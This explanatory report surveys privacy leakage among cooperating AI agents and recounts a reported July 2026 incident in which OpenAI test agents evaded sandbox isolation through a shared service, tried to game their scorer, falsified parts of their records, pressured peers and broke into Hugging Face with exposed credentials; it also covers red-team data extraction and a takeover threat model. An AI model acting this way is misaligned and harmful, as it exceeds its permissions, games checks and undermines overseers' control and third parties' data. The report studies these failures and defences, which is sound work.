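El Yagoubi and colleagues built 1,000 tasks, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with invented private records, typically containing 29 items such as diagnoses or account numbers. The task needed only about three of them. Two specialists rated how necessary each item was. Each of five models attempted every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. The researchers dropped 21 failed attempts, leaving 4,979 pairs of runs. The table shows how many runs exposed at least one item that the task didn't need.

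| Where the item appeared | One agent | Coordinator and worker |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | none to check | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | none to check | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the group runs, sensitive data appeared in the agents' messages or memory but not in the final output. Data was exposed somewhere in 68.9% of runs, so an audit of outputs alone would miss about three in five of the runs that exposed data. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

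The rates varied enormously between models:

| Model | Final output of the group | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

All five models date from 2024, so these figures may not hold for current ones. Because the groups had only two members, the study also can't show whether oversharing increases with group size.

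The comparison with single agents is hard to interpret. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that groups may have produced cleaner outputs because the coordinator received more structured instructions. The total for groups is higher partly because the study checked more places for leaks. A single agent can't send messages to other agents, but it has access to all 29 items, including about 26 that it doesn't need, and the study doesn't count that access as exposure.

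Messages exposed unneeded data about as often in runs without an attack (69.3%) as in runs with a weak attack (70.6%) or a strong one (66.3%). In a smaller test of four popular software frameworks for building groups of agents, the rate was only 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the absence of attacks in the smaller test, but the main results contradict this. So does another of their experiments, which used two of the same frameworks and had a rate of only 31.5%, even though two thirds of its tasks included an attack. Something else about the main experiment must have roughly doubled the rate, so its 68.8% is a poor guide to other systems.

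That last experiment also tested whether the agents needed the data they passed on. The researchers added a program that masked unneeded items in messages and shared memory, which cut the rate from 31.5% to 2.4%. With masking, the agents completed 73.9% of tasks, down from 78.6%, so they could do most of their work without the extra data.

In a sample of 100 tasks per model, agents also sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. This is closer to leakage in the strict sense, because a real tool might belong to another company.

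### Agents that represent different people

A message between two agents working for the same clinic stays inside the clinic, but when agents represent different people, telling another agent a secret is the same as telling an outsider. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 200 negotiations among three to seven agents. There was no attacker, but each agent had private information that affected which deals it could accept.

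In one task, the agents had to agree on a plan for at least 400 megawatts of renewable energy costing no more than $500 million. A commissioner's agent knew about a planned data centre that made a deal urgent and was covered by a confidentiality agreement. In a sample run with GPT-5, this agent told another negotiator that a huge new project was coming.

Juneja and colleagues ran the negotiations with and without explicit instructions about what to keep private. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether each secret could be inferred from the transcript.

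| Model | Secrets revealed without instructions | Secrets revealed with instructions | Revealed in full with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Telling the agents what to keep private helped surprisingly little. However, most of the disclosures were only hints, such as an agent remarking that a project's success would help its career. The researchers asked the judge about each secret specifically, but an opposing negotiator who didn't know what to look for might have missed many of the hints.

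These rates aren't comparable with those from AgentLeak, because Juneja and colleagues counted the share of secrets that leaked, whereas El Yagoubi and colleagues counted the share of runs in which anything leaked. The negotiations were also designed to make private information matter to the outcome, so an agent that never explains why it rejects an offer may fail to get a deal.

When Anthropic's experiment split facts among the members of each group, most groups failed to combine what their members knew, whereas these agents revealed facts they should have kept to themselves. Agents seem to be poor at judging what others need to know, so they can share too little in one setting and too much in another.

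### Piecing together a company's secrets

A secret can also leak in fragments that look harmless separately. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an observer could learn from a single research agent's web searches. The agent had access to a company's private documents and had to answer a chain of questions, each depending on an earlier answer. The observer was another language model, which saw the agent's web queries in order but not the documents or the agent's answers. A search provider might see something similar.

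In one example, the agent has to find how much online traffic at a retailer called Lee's Market grew in 2020. The answer, 15%, is in a private document, but the agent also searches the web for it twice. The next question depends on that answer, so the agent's third query includes the figure 15%. By combining the three queries, the observer can guess that 15% was the answer to the first two searches, which no single query reveals.

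Gurung and colleagues wrote 1,001 of these tasks and used 344 of them, all about one company, for the main tests. Across six models, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 9.7% to 42.9% of tasks. With the small model Qwen3-4B, it did so in 34.0% of tasks, from an average of only 3.8 web queries per task.

These figures include partial matches and cases where the researchers gave the observer the private question and asked for the answer. When the observer had to come up with a claim by itself and get it completely right, it succeeded in 2.3% to 14.6% of tasks. A more capable observer might do better. On a sample of 100 tasks, the headline rate for Qwen3-4B rose from 38.3% to 52.0% when Claude Opus 4.7 replaced the usual model as both observer and judge.

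An agent can do its job well without leaking more. Gemma 4 31B solved the most tasks (63.6%) and leaked the least. But training an agent only to succeed can make it leak more. When Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way, its success rate rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but its leakage also rose, from 34.0% to 51.8%, partly because it sent almost twice as many web queries. When they also penalised leakage during training, leakage fell to 6.5% and the success rate was nearly as high, at 58.1%.

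The study used one agent at a time, but it has implications for organisations that run many. If each task leaks with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ tasks leaks is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At 9.7%, the lowest leak rate among the six models, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 20 tasks leaks data if leaks are independent. Even at 6.5%, the chance is 74%. Agents that share a model probably leak on similar tasks, which would lower these chances, but a 9.7% rate would still average about two leaks in 20 tasks.

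Dividing one task among several agents wouldn't necessarily help either. A search provider that recognised the company could still see all the queries, while a check on each agent would cover only that agent's share. However, Gurung and colleagues gave their observer a complete record of one task at a time. A real provider would see queries from many tasks and users mixed together, which could make the secrets harder to reconstruct.

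### Assembling profiles from public traces

Sometimes the fragments are already public. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a single agent that starts with a person's name and workplace, searches the web, and uses what it finds to decide where to look next. They first tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists and had human experts research the same people.

| Who did the research | Facts found per person | Facts that were accurate | Time per person |
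|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. The paper's abstract gives this cost along with a time of within 10 minutes, but only other versions were that fast. GPT-4o refused to build a profile in 30% of cases, and the other two models in the table refused in about 3%.

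Computer scientists have unusually detailed public records, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers from a wider range of backgrounds. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found an average of 68 facts about each volunteer in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed that 92% were correct.

Many of the facts in the first test were unremarkable, such as achievements and online accounts, and a count of facts gives an award the same weight as a home address. But some combinations were much more revealing. One volunteer had posted about cafés near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. From these posts, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly travel routine, where their family lived and roughly how wealthy they were. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was deeply shocked. Every post was already public, so no system had leaked anything, but a stalker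 or a fraudster could have used the result.

Groups of agents would do this kind of profiling faster without having to cooperate, because each profile is a separate job. The speedup would come from adding agents rather than from emergent behavior, but that wouldn't make the profiling any less harmful to the people profiled. At the speed of the Gemini version, one agent would need about two weeks to profile 1,000 people, while 100 agents could do it in three and a half hours. Either way, it would cost under $3,000.

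### Agents with email accounts and files

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. They could use email and file storage, run commands on their own virtual computers, and talk to people and some of the other agents on a chat server.

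One researcher told Ash, an agent he did not own, that he urgently needed help with some missing emails. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent him the full text of nine unrelated emails.

The researchers also planted invented personal details in the mailbox of another agent, Jarvis. When a researcher asked for the social security number in an email, Jarvis refused. But when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the social security number, bank account and medical details. Jarvis apparently recognised that the first request was suspicious, but not that the second would reveal the same information.

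Some disclosures happened when nobody was trying to extract information. Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. It posted the account on the lab's chat server and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so the names left the lab.

These cases show that such disclosures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for examples of failure, not measuring rates. They also gave the agents unusually broad permissions and ignored the software's advice not to let untrusted people talk to the agents directly. In each case the information came from a single agent, so the disclosures didn't depend on the agents working together.

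A second agent doesn't always add a safeguard. One researcher emailed two agents, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, and one remarked on the "good redundancy". But both had checked the story by asking that same chat account, so an impostor who really had taken it over would have fooled them both. Similarly, two models with correlated errors can accept the same false claim. Malicious instructions can also spread from agent to agent, so an attacker may not need direct contact with the agent that holds the data.

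### Tests and real cases

These results can't be combined into one overall leak rate because the researchers counted different things. Lahjouji and Colaco also point out that no existing benchmark follows an agent across all its sources of data under a single privacy policy. They identify leaks from combined data and leaks that build up over several sessions as the risks that current protections cover least well. For example, an agent might save a detail in memory while helping one person and later reveal it to another. A test that starts afresh with every task would miss this.

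The evidence is strongest for oversharing, weaker for leakage and weakest for harm. AgentLeak used invented patients and clients, and Chen and colleagues profiled people who had agreed to take part. None of these studies documents interacting agents harming someone by disclosing sensitive data outside a test. A real intrusion did occur in July 2026, when OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

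## What happened when about 1,200 OpenAI agents began to cooperate?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In each task of the benchmark, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and put each in its own sandbox, a virtual computer that should have kept it away from the internet and the other agents.

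The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to contact each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, mostly about how to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

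### Impossible tasks and a shared message board

Many of the agents had tasks that probably no one could complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Some agents also had enough computing budget to run for days, which gave them plenty of time to look for another way to pass.

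All the sandboxes could fetch software from the same internal service, and agents discovered that they could leave messages there for others to find, a form of stigmergy. OpenAI found that the habit had begun during training in May, often with agents leaving notes for themselves. In early July the agents' activity broke the service, and OpenAI wiped the messages when it rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next day.

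One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, decided that the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours before this one, but it was never nearly as popular.

The group soon found a way to cheat. Within an hour, one agent suggested that agents could calculate the flag for any task from published information. Another agent had extracted its own flag and could confirm that the method gave the same answer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the full report, says all this took less than four hours.

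The agents could have submitted their flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would review the record of their actions and reject any flag that they had not obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Because the same source had misled all the agents, discussion did not correct their mistake. They spent the next few days trying to fool the nonexistent check, and OpenAI says their scores did not improve.

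### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything".

While it was active, the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on the first day and about 5% two days later, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, so its influence extended beyond the assignments it sent. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

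To avoid interfering with each other, agents gave shared files and tools an "owner" and used commands such as HOLD, STOP and VETO. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate with a copy checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

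However, the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead because none did. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue with its programs and ignored requests to pause.

Some conventions spread by copying, as in the naming game. An agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. A few hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main message list had become too long, and others adopted it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents sent a total of 429 signed messages, but METR found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

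### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent could learn some things about the scorer only by submitting its work, but it stopped running as soon as it submitted. Agents got around this by arranging for automatic messages to reach the board after they had stopped. A mistake could make the agent fail its task, and only other agents could benefit from the result.

The coordinator therefore assigned some agents as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part in such experiments. In the most successful case METR describes, about half a dozen agents helped one volunteer prepare, and the volunteer's final message revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

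Agents sometimes pressured volunteers. One volunteer tried to delay a different experiment, which would probably have ruined its task. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost and that the information would save hundreds. The volunteer had earlier reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." A third agent, also urged by a peer, tried something that might shut it down permanently. It never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the attempt.

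METR sees "substantial peer altruism" in this, but many volunteers were giving up less than it seems. Some had almost run out of budget, and others had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and believed that this disqualified them. Agents could be more cautious when they thought they had something to lose. The agent that invented the automatic messages removed its own messages a few minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the group.

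### From exposed credentials to private data

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. Agents looked for records of other AI systems attempting similar tests, which might show how the scorer worked, and some of those records were in restricted datasets on the platform. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and it posted them on the board. There were 14 credentials, according to OpenAI's longer technical report.

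Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers. Once a second agent had confirmed this, hundreds of others dropped their projects and joined in. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part.

Over the next two days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some of the company's own credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One agent leaked data by copying rows from a private dataset into a public one.

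The agents broke in and took the data directly, so this was not an inference attack. The group mattered because a credential found by one agent was soon available to hundreds. Even if an inspector had confirmed that a sandbox contained no passwords when its agent started, the agent could have picked one up from the board a few days later.

On 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended them, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to investigate. That day, agents that ran on a different model and had taken no part in the original attack found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator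 access.

### Why the agents joined

METR used an AI model to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
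| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate because the same records might have helped with both, and METR's investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. Only a quarter of the agents seem to have joined because another agent assigned them to, so a common incentive probably explains more of the attack than obedience does.

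Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code, but dropped its doubts when a message told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. One agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, saying it would be social engineering, although the agent was probably involved in the hacking itself. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

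Nobody asked the agents to form this group, but OpenAI's training may have encouraged them to cooperate. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. That training was supposed to apply only when agents had an official collaboration tool, but OpenAI believes the habit carried over to other situations. Serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run that contributed to the model.

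### What the group added

METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. For example, agents built easier versions of many of the test programs, though METR never saw them get the test to use one. They also developed ways to falsify parts of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsifications, but all the ones METR noticed were obvious, small-scale tests.

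The clearest emergent capability was learning about the scorer from agents that had already submitted. A single agent, however capable, could not have done this because it would have stopped running before the information arrived. Other results might be due only to the number of agents. One agent found both the credentials and the first serious weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and with so many searching, one might have done so without a message board. An equal-resource comparison would need the same number of agents with no way to communicate, and nobody has reported one.

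METR also says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents did not find a general way past the scorer in the period METR studied. Some of their joint work was poor. For example, after two waves of unexpected resets of their virtual computers, one agent used the gap between them to predict a third wave and persuaded others to hurry their plans. The third wave came much later than predicted.

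These agents were simple only in comparison with the group. They could find previously unknown security flaws, write software and reason about what the group needed. The incident is therefore good evidence that capable agents can organise themselves without permission, but weak evidence of what a group of much weaker agents would do.

It is also unclear whether the group was itself an agent. Agents rebuilt the board after OpenAI wiped it, as a group with a goal might, but agents with the same training and the same impossible tasks might have done so even if the group had no goal of its own.

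### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly released model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The agents reading the transcripts made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they lied. They also often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, which may have made the group seem better coordinated than it was.

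OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential information, but METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It estimates that its data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The investigation did not cover the later attacks on OpenAI's systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage at Hugging Face.

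### A warning shot, a step towards takeover or a tribe

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. It says the agents could pool their work and achieve far more than any could alone, though the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

The company also admits that it missed early signs. One of its teams noticed the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert linked the alert to agents using such a board and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings.

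Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave a more alarming interpretation, speaking for herself. Six months earlier, researchers had documented single agents cheating by editing a test or looking up an answer. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from that cheating to AI systems taking control. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then disable the monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually gain control as the company handed over more of its work.

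The incident supports the first part of this argument better than the rest. It shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale and continue a project after individual members stop. But these agents were trying to pass a test, and METR found little sign that they were trying to deceive people rather than the automated scorer. Cotra acknowledges this, but thinks they could easily have hidden their activity from people if they had tried. If that is right, the next group might be much harder to notice.

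Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents were a tribe, not a swarm. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as ants and birds do, while a tribe has shared norms, members who make sacrifices for it, and institutions that outlast them. Morris sees all three in the agents' commands, risky experiments and signed messages, and says they appeared in the same order as in human evolution, but much faster.

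"Tribe" describes the organisation better than "swarm", because the agents had coordinators, handed over projects and discussed what the group needed. The comparison with human evolution is weaker. The agents did not have to invent vetoes, mailboxes and signatures, because language models are trained on human writing that describes them. Morris also compares the falsified records to a community managing its reputation, but the agents falsified them to try to get past a scorer. The group also had features of a swarm, since most agents found it through traces in a shared service and hundreds switched to the attack within hours.

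### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights the whole community shares. It says the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

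The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Xinhua reports that the state is asking the court to end the alleged practices, make the defendants surrender any profits from them, and impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for each proven violation of the state's unfair competition law.

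OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. The case is at an early stage, and the state has not yet proved its allegations, which concern what the company did and told the public. The court can therefore decide the case without settling whether the agents were a swarm, a tribe or 700 separate programs.

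## Which protections work for a group and not only for each agent?

Separate sandboxes failed to keep OpenAI's agents apart because all of them could reach one internal service. Even without such a gap, controls on single agents can fail because an outsider may combine answers that were each permitted. People have also done harm by combining models that developers had judged safe individually.

Protecting a group's data requires tracking what its members have collectively received and disclosed. The agents could try to do this themselves.

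### Agents that judge each question

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether agents can protect a secret by thinking about a question before they answer it. They wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each held one harmless table, much like the pharmacy's accounts, orders and product agents. Each agent knew what kind of data the others held but not the contents. An attacker, played by the model Qwen3-32B, questioned the agents one at a time and tried to work out a sensitive fact by combining their answers. In harmless versions, the questioner had to combine answers in the same way to reach a fact that wasn't sensitive.

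The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for each scenario, so the results show how well the agents withhold information from someone who already knows what to ask. This is close to the worst case the agents could face from an attacker of that ability.

The first figure in each table cell is the share of sensitive cases in which the attacker failed, and the second is the share of harmless cases in which the questioner succeeded.

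| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Reasoning about the questioner's aims | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Several votes by one agent, any of which can block | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Pooled histories, and any agent can block | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

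With ordinary reasoning, Qwen agents let the attacker succeed in 68.9% of sensitive cases, the same rate at which harmless questioners succeeded. The two rates were also equal for Gemini agents. The agents apparently didn't distinguish the attacker's questions from harmless ones, and the attacker probably failed for the same reasons that harmless questioners did. Giving Gemini agents a list of dangerous combinations and a record of past questions raised protection only to 39.1%.

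In the second defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and what one more answer would reveal. This protects most secrets, but the agents treat everyone as suspect, and harmless questioners succeed only 53% to 62% of the time.

In the pooled version, the agents share their records of questions and answers, but not their tables. They then vote, and a single objection blocks an answer. The agents answer more harmless questions this way, presumably because an agent that can see what the others have disclosed doesn't have to assume the worst. But pooling had the highest average of the two figures only with Gemini. A GPT-5 agent that had the list and its own past questions did about as well alone, and with 119 scenarios a gap of a point or two could easily be chance. Even the best combination, Gemini with pooling, handled both versions of a scenario correctly only 61.8% of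 the time.

All the stronger defences also relied on the list of dangerous combinations, which somebody has to write. The attacker was a single agent. If ten agents posed as ten customers and asked one question each, a pooled history would help only if the defenders suspected the customers were working together.

A veto for each agent becomes expensive in a large group. If each agent wrongly objects to a share $f$ of harmless questions, independently of the others, a question gets past $n$ agents with probability

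$$(1-f)^n$$

With $f = 5\%$, that is 86% for three agents, 60% for ten and 8% for fifty. Agents that share a model will often raise the same false alarms, so the real loss should be smaller. But they will also often miss the same dangers.

The pooled history is itself sensitive because it collects the fragments that the agents have given out. Anyone who obtains it can combine them, which the defence was supposed to prevent. A separate checker could hold the history and send the agents only a decision on whether to answer. Even then, an attacker can infer from a refusal that the missing piece matters.

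### The Chinese Wall rule

Financial firms have long barred analysts who know one company's plans from advising its competitor, so that they don't have to judge every question. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into rules that a computer can enforce. The system groups the files of competing companies into a "conflict of interest class". Users may start with any company's files, but after that they can't open the files of another company in the same class.

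Suppose a consultancy has two oil companies and a bank as clients, and one of its AI agents makes these requests in order:

| Request | Files already opened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | None | Allowed |
| Bank A | Oil Company A | Allowed, because a bank and an oil company don't compete |
| Oil Company B | Oil Company A, Bank A | Refused |
| More from Oil Company A | Oil Company A, Bank A | Allowed |

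If the agent had started with Oil Company B, the system would have denied it access to Oil Company A's data instead. A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because whether access is allowed depends on what the agent has already seen.

Suppose a second agent has opened the files of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first agent saves a note about Oil Company A in the bank's files and the second reads it, the second knows about both oil companies, even though neither agent has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that a user may write to a company's files only if that user can't read identifiable data about any other company. They prove that, under both rules, identifiable data never leaves the files of the company it concerns.

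They also insist that the rules apply to the person, not to each program the person runs. Otherwise, someone could read two competitors' files by opening each in a different program. Likewise, if the system kept a separate history for each AI agent, a user with ten agents could read the files of ten competitors. The wall has to surround all the agents that work for one user, and any others they can exchange messages with.

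The same rule could protect the pharmacy's customers if names and purchases belonged to one class. No group of agents could then learn what Maria Lopez had bought, but no group could post her parcel either, because that requires both her name and her order.

This kind of drawback is built into the rule. A firm that advises five competing car makers needs at least five analysts, and if all five have already worked for Oil Company A, none can take on Oil Company B. With AI agents, the firm would need five groups that can't communicate with each other. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that the rule for writing is also very strict, because it lets a user write to only one object, and only early on. He proposed letting the conflicts change as data moves, which adds walls but forbids less writing.

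Brewer and Nash let everyone read data that no longer identifies a company, and they assume that data can be disguised this well. That assumption is doubtful for personal data, as Alice's case illustrates.

### Labels that travel with the data

A wall keeps the fragments apart. Information-flow control lets agents combine them but keeps track of who may receive the result. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command-line tool for AI agents, sets out the usual method. Each piece of data carries a label, here the set of people who may read it. If an agent uses one piece with readers $R_1$ and another with readers $R_2$, only people in both sets may read what it produces:

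$$R = R_1 \cap R_2$$

Before any data leaves, the system checks that every recipient is in $R$.

Suppose the accounts team, the delivery team and the pharmacist may read customers' names, while the orders team, the delivery team and the pharmacist may read purchases. A document that uses both can go only to the delivery team and the pharmacist. The delivery team can then get the parcel to Maria without the accounts team finding out what is in it.

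But if the marketing department may read both tables separately, the same calculation also lets it read the combination. These labels stop data from reaching the wrong people, but they don't protect a combination that is more sensitive than its parts. For that, each label must also record where the data came from, and somebody must write a rule that names the forbidden combinations. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced protection, because it is the only type in their survey that covers both combined answers and leaks that build up across sessions. How well it does so depends on how well those rules are written.

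Language models also make labels hard to use precisely. In ordinary software, one can follow a value from step to step, but a model mixes everything it reads. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), the only option currently is to assume that a model's output carries every label of its inputs. An agent that reads one confidential email would then have to treat everything it writes afterwards as confidential. In a group, one restricted message on a shared forum would restrict the later work of every agent that read it.

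*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a partial solution that keeps labelled data away from the model that plans the work and has a second model handle it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source. It also warns that cautious rules can prevent an agent from releasing the specific facts its task requires, and recommends using labels in addition to strict access controls.

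There is some evidence that tracking works. Tallam reports that the PCAS system, which records how each message and tool result depends on earlier ones, raised compliance with a set of policies from 48% to 93%. PCAS checks each action itself instead of relying on the model's judgement. However, it depends on tracking every route that data can take, and a message left in a software service that nobody thought of as a channel carries no label.

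### One privacy budget for the group

For statistics, the protection can be a numerical limit on how much the answers reveal about any one person, as in differential privacy. Separate limits for each agent add up when agents share their answers, so the safe approach is to count every agent's questions toward one shared limit. Once the group reaches that limit, the database gives no new answers.

When a group shares a privacy limit, one agent should ask each question and pass the answer on to the others. Suppose 100 agents with a total limit of 1 all need to know how many patients at a clinic have diabetes, and the true count is 43. If each agent asks separately with a limit of 0.01, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 141 to every answer, which makes each answer useless. If one agent asks with the full limit, the standard deviation is only 1.4, and that agent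 can share the answer without using any more of the limit.

When the questions differ, somebody must divide the budget among them. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) divides a budget among the private values that one agent uses in a conversation, giving more to values that affect the result more. In one of its formulas, the best share is proportional to the square root of a value's influence, so a value with four times the influence gets twice the budget. A group could divide its budget among questions in the same way. If agents could draw on a shared budget whenever they liked, one busy agent could use it up, much as agents flooded the job queue in Anthropic's experiment.

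Another option, which Lahjouji and Colaco describe, is to fix the accuracy that a decision requires and give up as little privacy as possible to reach it. This suits an important medical decision better than a fixed privacy budget, which may leave the answer too vague to use, but it makes the total privacy loss harder to predict.

The ledger also has to cover everyone who might share answers. The two hospitals Alice visited had no common ledger, and neither knew it needed one. Noise is suitable only for statistics, so it doesn't work for a booking agent, which needs the patient's actual name.

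### Sending less

Data minimisation works even if nobody knows which agents are in contact, because an agent can't pass on what it never received. It would still help somewhat if the agents had a secret message board. AgentLeak also found that masking unneeded details had fairly small drawbacks.

Lahjouji and Colaco list gentler alternatives to deleting a detail: replacing a name with a code, replacing a value with a broader one ("in her forties" for a date of birth) and summarising. Some companies already generate restricted views of their databases, each tied to a stated purpose, and an agent could query one of these instead of the full table. With any method, a change strong enough to protect someone may also spoil the task. The change also has to be made before the data spreads, because none of the controls in the survey can yet delete or revoke what agents have already written to memory.

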